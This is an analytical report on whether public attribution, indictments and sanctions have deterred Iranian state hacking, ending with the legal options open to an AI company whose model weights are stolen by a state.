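APT33 mainly attacked aviation and energy companies, many of them Saudi. The security company FireEye published the first big report on it in September 2017, including the online name of one member. The group then launched a new campaign every few months. In December 2018 it attacked oil and gas companies with malware that wipes computers, and three security companies described the attack within about a week. By February 2019 it was trying to break into a Saudi chemical company. Its quiet periods did not coincide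 with the reports.

APT34, which researchers link to the MOIS, seems to have read their reports about it, since some versions of its malware created files named after FireEye. It often updated its tools, but only one disclosure clearly interrupted its work. In March 2019 an anonymous source called Lab Dookhtegan published the group's hacking tools, a list of 13,000 stolen credentials and compromised systems, and details about people connected with the ministry. By June the group was back with three new pieces of malware and was posing on LinkedIn as researchers from the University of Cambridge.

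The leak may have hurt the group more than an ordinary company report would because it named people. But it also exposed the group's tools, so we can't tell from the pause whether the names or the tools mattered more. The students thought an insider might have been responsible, which would have given the ministry another reason to stop work and investigate. Columbia SIPA cites an interview with one FireEye analyst for the judgement that only this leak disrupted the group.

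US prosecutors had not charged anyone in APT33 or APT34, so those groups provide no direct evidence about the effect of indictments. Prosecutors had charged members of four other state groups. Both Chinese groups disappeared, the Russian one paused and the North Korean one continued. With so few cases, and both apparent successes in China, it is hard to tell whether the Chinese groups disappeared because of the charges or because of something particular to China.

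The choice of groups may also have made exposure look less effective than it is. The students picked well-known groups that had been exposed many times, which excluded any group that gave up after its first exposure.

### Most published addresses were already out of use

Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied the easily replaced details that the Columbia students had left out, known as "indicators of compromise". These are traces of an attack, such as the address of a server that hackers have used, and security companies sell lists of them. US officials argue that publishing indicators hinders hackers by forcing them to replace whatever has been exposed.

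Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, using indicators from two leading suppliers. A partner organisation searched for these indicators in nearly a year of traffic records from several government networks, covering September 2023 to September 2024. Because the partner had kept the old records, the researchers could see whether an address had been active before the supplier published it. Their main analysis covered 50 days on either side of publication, and they repeated it with windows of up to 150 days.

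About 248,000 indicators turned up in the main analysis. For 81 percent of them, the last sighting came before publication. The median last sighting was 27 days before it, so customers who used the lists to block attacks were mostly blocking addresses that the hackers had finished with. (The lists could still help them find old break-ins.)

The researchers also used a statistical model to compare sightings of each indicator before and after its publication. The chance of seeing an indicator on a given day was 3.2 percentage points lower afterwards. This fits the idea that publication drives hackers away, but sightings had usually begun to fall weeks earlier, so the decline may have been happening anyway.

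These figures measure what happened to servers, not what the hackers wanted. If a group rents a new server every 20 days and a supplier publishes each address 30 days after the group leaves it, every address will look abandoned even though the group never stopped attacking. If the group replaced its servers every 10 days instead, each address would fall out of use sooner, but the group would still be attacking just as often.

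Bouwman and colleagues suggest that hackers may change servers quickly because they expect someone to expose them. If so, the practice of publishing indicators makes hacking more work, even when no single publication has much effect. A comparison of the days before and after a publication would miss this, because the hackers were already changing servers quickly before it.

The study has no separate results for Iranian hackers. The suppliers had labelled very few of the indicators by country, and the researchers could not check whether each sighting was a real attack. They had hoped to study indicators published by governments, but there were too few. An FBI alert might work differently from a commercial list, since anyone can read it, including the hackers. Alerts that describe malware should also delay hackers more than lists of addresses do, because writing new malware takes longer than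 renting a new server.

### Can stigma deter a hacker?

A doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, makes a more hopeful argument about indictments. Nguyen (2022), in *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, argues that they can deter hackers without an arrest, because they publicly label the accused as criminals. How well this works is supposed to depend on the motive:

- Status seekers want prestige or dominance, for themselves or their country. The label takes away what they were after, so they should stop.
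- Thrill seekers don't gain much from hacking, so the stigma and the risk of arrest should outweigh the fun.
- Profit seekers keep their money whatever anyone calls them, so they will probably carry on.

In the dissertation, Nguyen tests this with case studies of people from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia who were charged under the main US hacking law. For each case, Nguyen infers a motive from how the hackers behaved and then looks for reports of later attacks.

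The clearest Iranian case is SamSam, ransomware whose attacks stopped after prosecutors charged two men in November 2018. A researcher told Wired that the latest attack had come four days before prosecutors announced the charges. The sudden stop is good evidence that something that week made a difference, possibly the charges or the sanctions that came with them.

The motive Nguyen's dissertation assigns to the SamSam hackers is much less convincing. They collected their ransoms in Bitcoin, and by Nguyen's own rules, taking digital currency is usually an obvious sign of profit-seeking. But Nguyen classes them as thrill seekers, noting that they attacked hospitals and cities instead of richer targets, asked for fairly small ransoms and never sold their malware. They also seemed to taunt their victims and Sophos, a security company that was studying them.

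A hacker who wanted money could have done all of this. Victims are more likely to pay a ransom they can afford, and selling the malware would have meant dealing with strangers who might inform on the two men. Sophos believed that many private companies had been attacked and kept quiet, in which case hospitals and cities may stand out only because they reported the attacks. Nguyen considers this and finds it unlikely. The classification matters because if the two men wanted money, SamSam is a case of profit seekers who apparently stopped, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

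The other Iranian cases raise similar doubts.

| Case | Motive according to Nguyen | Outcome according to Nguyen | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monica Witt, the American defector | Prestige for Iran | Possibly deterred | Her alleged part in the hacking ended about four years before the charges |
| The four hackers charged with Witt | Profit | Not deterred | They allegedly spied for the IRGC, and the later attacks are linked to their organisation, not to them by name |
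| Mabna Institute | Prestige | Not deterred | The theory predicts that they would stop |
| Interference in the 2020 US election | Profit and dominance | Not deterred | The alleged aim was to influence voters, not to make money |

Nguyen's theory leaves so much room for interpretation that almost any outcome can be made to fit. Nguyen counts large-scale data theft as profit-seeking because data is valuable, even if nobody sells it, so many government spies become profit seekers. But Nguyen usually counts the theft of aircraft designs as prestige-seeking. For Mabna, where the theory seems to fail, Nguyen argues that simultaneous sanctions weakened the effect of the charges.

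For three other Iranian cases, all from September 2020, the dissertation mostly uses the hackers' motives to predict how well the charges worked, without showing that the hackers stopped. A fairer test would ask people to judge each motive from the indictment without knowing what the hackers did next. If their judgments agreed with one another and predicted who stopped, the theory would be much more persuasive.

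### What happened in China

The best-known evidence that indictments work comes from China. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant reported that the hacking group APT1 was a Chinese army unit and had stolen data from 141 organisations. On 19 May 2014 US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with hacking American companies, including the metal producers Alcoa and U.S. Steel. Columbia SIPA found no recognisable APT1 activity after the charges.

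Chinese hacking in general also seemed to decline from the middle of 2014, FireEye reported in 2016. That was more than a year before Presidents Obama and Xi agreed, in September 2015, that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies compete.

The agreement can't have started a decline that began more than a year earlier, though it may have prolonged it. Nguyen argues that the timing points to the charges. But several other things were happening in China at about the same time:

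- Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control.
- An anti-corruption campaign was targeting officials, and some military hackers had been stealing for money on the side.
- Political and economic spying was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service.

The United States had also shown that it could get a suspect arrested. By August 2014 Canada was holding Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom American prosecutors accused of helping to steal military aircraft designs. A Chinese hacker who became more cautious that summer might have been reacting to Su's arrest rather than to the charges against five officers who were safe in China.

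It is also unclear how much of the hacking stopped. The Columbia students thought APT1's staff and targets had probably moved to other Chinese units. They reported APT10's silence only up to April 2020, 16 months after the charges. If the Treasury is right about Behzad Mesri, a hacker can keep working for much longer than that without being mentioned.

Analysts also disagree about whether China kept to the 2015 agreement, partly because the agreement banned theft only when the purpose was to help companies. Spying for national security was still allowed, and a jet engine design can be useful to both an airline supplier and an air force. An analyst who assumes a military purpose will count fewer violations than one who looks at the same thefts and assumes a commercial purpose.

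### Why Iran is a harder case

Detailed charges against its officers embarrassed China, which wanted foreign investment and had always denied stealing business secrets. Iran attracts much less foreign investment, and some of its hacking is meant to be noticed.

The United States also made a fairly narrow request of China, which could stop stealing for its companies but keep spying on the American government. Iran has no such agreement with the United States, and much of its hacking serves purposes it would find harder to give up, such as watching dissidents and taking revenge.

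The Columbia students expected exposure to do more damage in countries with few experienced hacking units, because those countries can't easily hand the work to another team. Like Hinck and Maurer, they also thought exposure should deter contractors more than government employees. Both points suggest that charges could work better against some Iranian groups than against the Chinese army, but the students had no charged Iranian group to test this on.

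### Why a quiet group may not have stopped

Security companies and prosecutors tend to notice a group when it is unusually busy, so its activity may fall afterwards by chance, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a group breaks into six companies in an average quarter, but the number varies between two and ten. If someone exposes the group after a quarter with ten break-ins, it will probably break into fewer companies the next quarter. A return to six would be a 40 percent fall, even if the hackers never heard that they had been exposed.

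To rule it out, researchers need to compare exposed groups with similar, equally active unexposed groups. The three studies couldn't do this. The groups in the Columbia study had all been exposed, Nguyen's hackers had all been charged, and the Delft researchers had data only on published indicators. A security company could run a proper experiment by withholding some indicators at random, but Bouwman and colleagues point out that this would raise ethical problems. The company would be leaving its customers open to attacks it knew about.

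Exposure also makes groups harder to recognise. Researchers identify a group largely by its tools, servers and habits, and hackers tend to change these once someone has described them. So a group may seem to have vanished just after a report or indictment came out when it has only switched to new tools. Even without such changes, researchers can struggle to tell Iranian groups apart. In February 2020 the Israeli company ClearSky attributed a long campaign to APT34 but could not rule out APT33 or APT39.

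Outsiders know only what security companies, victims and governments decide to publish. In 2018 the security company Dragos gave its full report on APT33 only to paying customers. The Columbia students acknowledged that they could not see what groups did between public reports, and warned that when APT33 seemed quiet, it was probably preparing its next attacks.

Counting all Iranian attacks together would avoid some of these problems, because the total would still include attacks by a group that had changed its name or tools. But the total also rises and falls with Iran's relations with its enemies, so a change would be harder to connect to any one indictment.

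## Has Iran as a state hacked less after being named?

There is no public sign that Iran has hacked less after being named. Known Iranian attacks have risen and fallen with the country's conflicts much more closely than with charges or sanctions. Two of the worst waves against American targets came in 2012–2013, before prosecutors had charged any of the hackers responsible, and in 2026, after they had charged dozens of Iranians. The measures may still have prevented some attacks, but that is hard to detect because the total depends so heavily on wars and nuclear talks.

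### Attacks and measures since 2012

The table lists the best-known operations linked to the Iranian state alongside the politics of the same year. The last column gives the number of defendants in the US hacking cases made public that year, starting in 2016 and leaving out the nine men whom prosecutors charged a second time in 2026.

| Year | Politics | Best-known operations | People charged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
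| 2012 | Western sanctions tighten; malware wipes computers at Iran's oil ministry | Computers wiped at the oil company Saudi Aramco; near-weekly attacks on US banks begin | – |
| 2013 | Hassan Rouhani becomes president; interim nuclear agreement | Bank attacks end; break-ins at the Bowman Dam and the power producer Calpine | – |
| 2014 | Nuclear talks | Attack on the casino company Las Vegas Sands | – |
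| 2015 | Nuclear deal | Mostly spying | – |
| 2016 | Sanctions relief begins | Wiping malware returns in Saudi Arabia | 7 |
| 2017 | Trump refuses to certify the deal | Theft from universities | 3 |
| 2018 | United States leaves the deal | University phishing continues; wiping attack on oil and gas companies | 11 |
| 2019 | IRGC put on the US terrorism list; Iran shoots down a US drone | Attempts to enter email accounts linked to a US presidential campaign | 5 |
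| 2020 | United States kills Soleimani | Attacks on Israeli water systems; threatening emails to US voters | 7 |
| 2021 | New nuclear talks | Ransom attacks | 2 |
| 2022 | Mass protests in Iran | Albanian government computers wiped | 3 |
| 2023 | War in Gaza from October | Charlie Hebdo; Swedish text messages; Unitronics controllers | 0 |
| 2024 | Iran and Israel attack each other directly | Trump campaign emails; Olympic advertising screens | 7 |
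| 2025 | Twelve-day war in June | More attacks on American companies around the war | 1 |
| 2026 | War from the end of February | Stryker; American water systems; refrigeration in French food shops | 8 |

The quiet years of the mid-2010s, which look like the best evidence that charges deter, began before the first big indictment. When prosecutors published it in March 2016, two years had passed since the last publicly known Iranian attack that damaged an American company's computers. Iran kept spying throughout. Anderson and Sadjadpour found that espionage was the main reason for its first decade of operations, so a fall in conspicuous attacks doesn't mean that the hackers had less work.

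Counting every incident instead of picking famous ones would help only a little, because each count leaves something out. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, which political scientists compile, covers operations between rival states and so misses most of Iran's hacking of its own citizens. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists publicly known state operations, but one entry can be a break-in at a single company or a campaign against hundreds of universities. Microsoft counts what it can see on its own products. In their public threat assessment, the US intelligence agencies give a judgement instead of a number, calling Iran's hackers a "significant" threat in 2021 and a "major" one in 2022.

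Politics also affects which attacks governments blame on Iran. James Lewis of CSIS wrote in 2016 that when the Department of Homeland Security briefed infrastructure companies on Iranian probing of their networks, the intelligence agencies would not let it say "Iran". He thought this was probably to protect the nuclear talks. A count based on public accusations will therefore be too low during negotiations, which makes diplomacy seem to reduce attacks more than it does.

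### Why the attacks on the banks ended

The attacks on American banks stopped nearly three years before the charges, so the charges can't be the reason. The dates don't perfectly fit the usual explanation, nuclear diplomacy, either. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in March 2013, but the regular attacks continued until May. They ended before Iranians elected Rouhani, who wanted a nuclear agreement, in June, and before the interim agreement in November. Anderson and Sadjadpour also point out that Iran's president does not control its hackers, so Rouhani could not simply have called them off.

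Better defence as an explanation for why the attacks stopped fits the dates more closely. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2016, they said that the FBI and private companies had cleaned up more than 95 percent of the known part of the hackers' botnets. They did not say when, so some of this work may have come after the attacks stopped. The persona that had claimed the attacks announced another round in the summer of 2013, but that round caused little disruption. Whoever was behind the persona apparently still wanted to attack the banks but could no longer do much harm.

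A third possibility is that Iran had lost its reason for attacking. But Lewis thought the attacks appeared to be a protest against sanctions, and those were still in force in May 2013.

In February 2014, three months after the interim agreement, Iranian hackers destroyed data at Las Vegas Sands. The company's owner, Sheldon Adelson, had suggested exploding a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. Diplomacy evidently did not stop all attacks on American companies, but after defence had probably ended the bank campaign, it probably helped to prevent another on that scale.

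### The 46 days before the United States left the deal

Prosecutors published the first Mabna charges on 23 March 2018. On 8 May, 46 days later, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal. Until then the deal was still in force, although many people expected it to collapse. The little evidence from those weeks is discouraging, since PhishLabs found the university phishing continuing unabated 13 days after the charges.

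After 8 May, it is almost impossible to separate the effect of the charges from that of the quarrel over the deal. Within a day of the announcement, the security company CrowdStrike noticed Iranian hackers sending malware to diplomats of US allies. In June 2019, with the two countries close to war in the Gulf, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of a rise in Iranian attacks on American companies and government agencies. Iran might have done even more without the charges, but any deterrent effect they had was smaller than the effect of the quarrel.

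### Two wars

By June 2025, when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, US prosecutors had charged more than 40 people. Nozomi Networks, a company that monitors industrial systems, counted 28 attacks by Iranian groups in May and June, up from 12 in the previous two months. These counts are small and cover only what the company's own sensors detected. At the end of June the FBI and other US agencies said they had seen no sign of a coordinated Iranian campaign in the United States.

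The war of 2026 has been much longer, and the attacks have done more damage. In March hackers destroyed data at Stryker, the American medical device company. Handala said it had reset more than 200,000 of the company's devices in 79 countries at once, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. The attack did disrupt Stryker's business, but both figures come from Handala, a persona that benefits from exaggeration.

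The same month, a group that US agencies call Iranian-affiliated began disrupting industrial controllers. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the hackers connected to controllers that their owners had left open to the internet, copied the program that controlled each machine, and changed or deleted parts of it. At one American victim, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some changes disabled emergency shutdowns and alarms, so operators would not have known anything was wrong. A few victims lost money or had to interrupt their work.

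The agencies thought this escalation was probably a response to the fighting. But the group had controlled seven of the listed internet addresses since January 2025, five months before the first war. So the hackers had prepared in peacetime, and the war seems to have affected when they attacked. The agencies compare the group to the CyberAv3ngers, who broke into at least 75 devices in an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, but do not say outright that the two are the same.

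### The water attacks and the dispute over who did them

In late July 2026, the pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, stopped. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* reports that the town's 1,700 residents relied on a storage tank for a couple of hours while workers took manual control of the pump. More than 30 other Minnesota water systems had similar trouble. In Clayton County, Georgia, where the utility serves 300,000 people, water pressure fell and officials told residents to boil their water, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*.

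The hackers had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, locking operators out. They needed little skill, because some of the devices still had their factory passwords. CISA (2026) warned that even careful utilities might be exposed through cellular modems that a supplier had installed without recording them. Utilities reported flooding and lost pressure, but there was no widespread disruption to water supplies. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR he couldn't remember so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

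Even for this one wave, estimates of its size depend on the source. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) counted states where utilities had made reports. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) relied on unnamed sources. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces CSIS's count from public reports. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives the first national figure from a federal agency.

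| Count | Result | What it can miss or include by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI and EPA, 30 July | At least 7 states | Misses utilities that noticed nothing or told nobody |
| ABC News, 4 August | At least 12 states | Covers "possible" intrusions, so may include false alarms |
| CSIS, August | 36 attacks in Minnesota, 9 in Michigan, a few in other states | Misses attacks that never reached the press |
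| CISA, late August | More than 100 systems in July | Counts systems that hackers targeted, whether or not they got in |

CISA's figure of 100 systems counts targets in a single month, while the figure of 75 devices for the 2023 campaign counts those that hackers broke into over a longer period. The difference between the two therefore doesn't show a rise of a third.

The federal alerts on the July attacks did not name a culprit. On 31 July President Trump blamed Minnesota and its Democratic governor, Tim Walz, saying, "I don't think there was an Iranian cyberattack." Walz replied that Trump knew exactly who was responsible. *Trump blames Minnesota for water systems cyber attack* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2026) reports evidence against Trump's claim. Federal agencies had warned of Iranian attacks on such controllers nine days earlier, and officials had told Minnesota that Iran was probably responsible.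 Utilities in at least six other states had also reported the same kind of attack, which failings in Minnesota could not explain.

The evidence that Iran was behind the attacks is strong but circumstantial. The equipment and methods resembled those of earlier Iranian operations, although another country's hackers could copy them. One expert told NPR, without giving a name, that intelligence connected the attacks to the IRGC. No persona claimed the attacks at first, but the CyberAv3ngers later did, calling them a warning to the United States and retaliation for attacks on Iranian infrastructure and the city of Minab. A late claim is weak evidence, because a group that wants attention has good reason to claim someone else's work.

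CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* suggests that Trump may have issued the denial to keep talks with Iran going, and two days later he said a deal was "imminent". If so, the denial repeats what Lewis described a decade earlier. It also undermines deterrence, because a threat to name and punish attackers is less credible when the president denies an Iranian attack. Trump's own homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, has said that Iran has hit American infrastructure with cyberattacks since the start of the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief*.

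CSIS doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the July attacks. The war had damaged their communications, and they had delegated authority to lower ranks because the United States was killing senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could have acted alone, or one faction could have been trying to wreck the negotiations. In either case, a threat against the leadership would not have targeted the people who decided to attack.

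### New names and new partners

Even if the number of attacks hasn't fallen, the measures might have changed how Iran carries them out. Hackers who fear exposure should start hiding more after governments name them. The measures can't explain habits the hackers already had before 2016.

Iran was already using personas and contractors before its hackers were named. A group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army was defacing opposition websites by December 2009, and two contractors carried out the bank attacks. Iran has used personas more in recent years. Microsoft counted 24 Iranian operations that combined hacking with propaganda in 2022, up from seven in 2021. The increase followed charges against two employees of Emennet Pasargad, the contractor that Microsoft held responsible for most of the operations. A state that mainly feared attention would be unlikely to respond by running more publicity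 campaigns.

Publicity is often the purpose of an attack. Alex Orleans of the security company Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that one aim was to frighten Americans and turn them against the war. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, thought Iran was also showing that it could cut off water to military bases and data centres. Naming Iran helps it send this kind of message, as long as nobody can prove who gave the order.

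Criminal partnerships are a more recent development. In August 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies described a group of Iranian hackers who sold ransomware gangs access to American networks and helped them lock victims' files for a share of the ransom. The group also stole information for the Iranian government. It hid its nationality from the gangs, possibly because victims who pay Iranian hackers risk violating sanctions. But the FBI thought the Iranian government probably hadn't approved the ransomware business, because the hackers worried about officials watching their cryptocurrency, so they may also have been hiding from Tehran.

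Companies have responded to being named most clearly by changing their names, since a contractor has little other reason to keep abandoning its reputation. But Emennet Pasargad kept hacking under each new name.

### What Iranian officials have said

Iranian officials nearly always deny the accusations. In 2016 the foreign ministry said the United States had no evidence for the charges over the attacks on banks. In 2018 it condemned the Mabna case, which accused Iranians of stealing foreign research, as provocative and said such measures would not stop the scientific progress of the Iranian people. Iran's mission to the United Nations denied interfering in the US elections of 2020 and 2024, and the government denied attacking Albania.

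At the same time, Iranian officials like to advertise what their hackers can do. Anderson and Sadjadpour noted this contradiction in 2018. Personas make it easier to advertise attacks while denying responsibility. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, writes that Tehran took credit for the attacks on Stryker and on the FBI director's email. However, the claims came from the Handala persona, and no Iranian official is known to have admitted either attack. When Handala claimed to have broken into California water systems, it cited Stuxnet and said that attacks on Iran would no longer go unanswered.

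Iran's government was more openly defiant after the American sanctions of August 2026, which covered much of the country's economy as well as members of an alleged MOIS hacking group. It promised "consequences", according to *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’* (Starks, 2026). No official has publicly suggested that Iran would hack less to avoid more charges. Officials could hardly do so without admitting that the hackers work for the state, so their public silence is weak evidence of what they discuss in private.

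### Would it have been worse without the measures?

Attacks can rise even when deterrence works. Suppose Iran carries out 40 disruptive attacks in a peaceful year, and a war would normally raise that to 200. If fear of charges and sanctions prevented 50 of them, the public would still see 150 attacks, nearly four times as many as before, and would probably conclude that the measures had failed.

The strongest argument that the indictments had some deterrent effect is that Iran has often been restrained. Lewis thought the attack on Saudi Aramco showed what Iran could do in the United States "if they thought they could get away with it". On this view, Iranian commanders learned from the indictments that they would not get away with it, because American investigators could trace an attack to a named person at a particular company. After the killing of Soleimani in 2020, many experts expected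 a destructive cyberattack on the United States, but none is publicly known to have followed. The same was true of the weeks after the American bombing in June 2025. Even in July 2026, most of the hackers' changes locked operators out of their equipment without making it dangerous.

But each of these cases has a simpler explanation. In 2020 and 2025 Iran answered with missiles, and it had good reason to fear that the United States would bomb it after a deadly cyberattack. Anderson and Sadjadpour had already described Iran's disruptive attacks as restrained and mostly tit-for-tat, including those from years before any of the hackers were charged. In July 2026, according to CSIS, the harm was limited because operators could switch to manual control. Hackers who had disabled safety alarms earlier that year were showing little restraint.

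The argument is more convincing for disruption. To build a criminal case, investigators have to learn how a group works, and they can use that knowledge to warn victims and clean infected computers long before they publish any charges. In 2020, for example, the FBI warned an American media company. Some attacks therefore probably failed because of the investigations behind the indictments, whether or not anyone in Tehran feared indictment.

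Evidence of deterrence would have to come from inside the Iranian state or from a careful comparison of its hacking units. The most direct evidence would be a leaked order or an intercepted conversation showing that a commander cancelled an operation for fear of charges. Researchers could also compare units' attacks during the present war. If units whose members the United States had named attacked American targets less than similar units it had not named, but attacked Israeli or Saudi targets just as often, fear of American measures would be a plausible reason. The IRGC-CEC unit behind the CyberAv3ngers offers little support for that argument, because the Treasury had sanctioned its commanders two years before the war and France blames the unit for one of the most damaging attacks of 2026.

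## What can the law do for an AI company attacked by a state?

The most valuable thing a hacker could take from an AI company is probably the weights of its best model, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run the model, and can retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions. Even if a court jails the thief, it can't get the copy back. Training methods are also impossible to take back once a rival has read them. If customer data is stolen, the company can at least reset passwords and warn people.

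Copying weights is also much faster than any legal process. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a hacker could copy in about four and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. According to Iran Watch's copy of the 2026 Mabna announcement, the Iranian hackers allegedly took about 31.5 terabytes from universities over several years.

### Has Iran broken into an AI developer?

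No well-known public case involves Iranian hackers breaking into an AI developer, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies can keep a breach quiet for a long time. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that in early 2023 a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where staff discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that executives had not informed the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

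Iranian state hackers have used AI companies' products, but that is a separate problem from stealing a model's weights. A company can close the account of someone who asks its chatbot for help with malware, but someone who has stolen the weights can run the model on his own machines, where the company can't see what he asks.

### Calling the FBI

The company's first legal step is to report the break-in, which it can do the same day. Before anyone repairs the affected computers, the company should copy their disks and memory and save the network logs, which many systems overwrite after a few weeks. Engineers will want to wipe and rebuild the machines as soon as possible, but that may destroy the only record of where the model weights went.

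Reporting an attack to the FBI is useful even if nobody is ever charged. The FBI may recognise the hackers' servers from another case, and it can ask foreign police to preserve a server before the hackers delete its contents. An AI company can't do either by itself.

### Which crime to charge

Federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Against an outside hacker, they would normally use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The law works less well against employees, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people don't break its ban on exceeding authorised access merely by misusing files they were allowed to open. An engineer whose job includes access to a model's weights could therefore copy them without committing that offence.

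The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 fills this gap with two crimes:

- Theft of trade secrets means taking them for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, while knowing or intending that this will harm the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years.
- Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while knowing or intending that this will benefit a foreign government, or a body it controls. The maximum is 15 years.

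In both cases, the information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company whose weights are stolen from a badly protected server could therefore lose in court.

The best test of these laws for AI so far is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and founded a company in China while still working for Google. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of each crime.

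In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He upheld the trade-secret convictions and sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors are appealing the espionage ruling.

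An Iranian contractor that stole model weights on the IRGC's orders would fit the definition of economic espionage better than Ding did. But prosecutors would have to prove the IRGC connection in court, perhaps with intelligence they would prefer to keep secret. Charges of hacking and ordinary trade-secret theft don't require that proof, and their shorter maximum sentence hardly matters if the defendants never leave Iran.

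Prosecutions of foreign companies can last much longer. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* describes a 15-year-old case against a group of Chinese steel companies, which prosecutors had accused of stealing DuPont's method for making a white pigment. The Justice Department dropped the case a few days into the trial.

### Sanctions on whoever uses the stolen secret

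Since January 2023 the US has also had a sanctions law for this kind of theft, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. It requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that seriously threatens US security or the economy. If the offender is a company, he must choose at least five of 12 penalties, which include freezing its assets and banning Americans from investing in it. Victims have no formal way to apply for sanctions, but King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) recommends that companies raise possible cases with the government.

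The State Department first used the law in February 2026, more than three years after Congress passed it, to sanction a Russian broker, its owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, had sold the broker eight components of secret hacking tools. In October the department used the law against five Chinese companies connected with Ding. They included Ding's own firm and MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had bought a stake in the firm, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

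Sanctions like these would do little to an IRGC contractor already under an embargo, but they could do more to a foreign company that bought a stolen model from it. OFAC could also list such a buyer under the clause in its cyber order that covers people who knowingly profit from stolen data. The Treasury Department used that clause in August 2026 against Arman Kahzadian, one of the Mabna defendants.

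### Why a company can't usefully sue Iran

A company can sue without a prosecutor's permission. Both the main hacking law and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allow victims to claim damages. But civil suits often fall short when the thief or the buyer is overseas, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out. When the thief is a government, the victim faces an additional obstacle.

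Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, people can't sue a foreign state in US courts unless one of the law's exceptions applies. This immunity also covers a state's ministries and armed forces, so it protects the MOIS and the IRGC. Three exceptions look promising at first, but none fits the theft of weights well:

- Victims can sue a state over some wrongs committed in the United States. But in 2017 an appeals court in Washington dismissed a case against Ethiopia by a man in Maryland, who said its government had infected his computer with spyware. The judges held that the whole wrong had to take place in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly run the spying from abroad.
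- They can also sue over a state's commercial activities. US courts generally don't regard spying by an intelligence service as commercial, even if the stolen information is worth a lot of money.
- Iran is on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, so Americans can sue it for killings, torture and hostage-taking. That exception is for deaths and injuries, not stolen files.

A contractor is easier to sue than a state because it is nominally a private company. WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2019, and the courts rejected NSO's argument that it was immune because it worked for foreign governments. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025, though the judge later reduced this to about $4 million. NSO fought the case, but an Iranian contractor would probably ignore a lawsuit. The AI company could then win by default and find nothing to collect. Even Iranian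 state money frozen in the United States would be hard to get, since victims of terrorism already have billions of dollars in unpaid judgments against Iran.

### Taking away the hackers' web addresses

Microsoft found a better use for a civil suit in March 2019, when it sued the unnamed members of Phosphorus, its name for the Iranian group also known as APT35 or Charming Kitten. The group had been sending people fake security warnings with links to websites that imitated Microsoft and other companies. A federal court in Washington let Microsoft take control of 99 of these sites.

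The suit doesn't need the hackers' cooperation, because American companies run the central registries for .com and .net addresses and have to obey a US judge. The company suing first asks for a temporary order in secret, so that the hackers have no time to move. Once the registry has transferred the addresses, anyone who clicks on an old link reaches a computer that Microsoft controls. This protects the victim and helps Microsoft find out whom the hackers were targeting. A company with its evidence ready can get such an order within days or weeks.

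Phosphorus continued its attacks. That October, Microsoft reported that the group had attacked 241 email accounts over 30 days in August and September and had got into four. Some of the 241 accounts were linked to a US presidential campaign.

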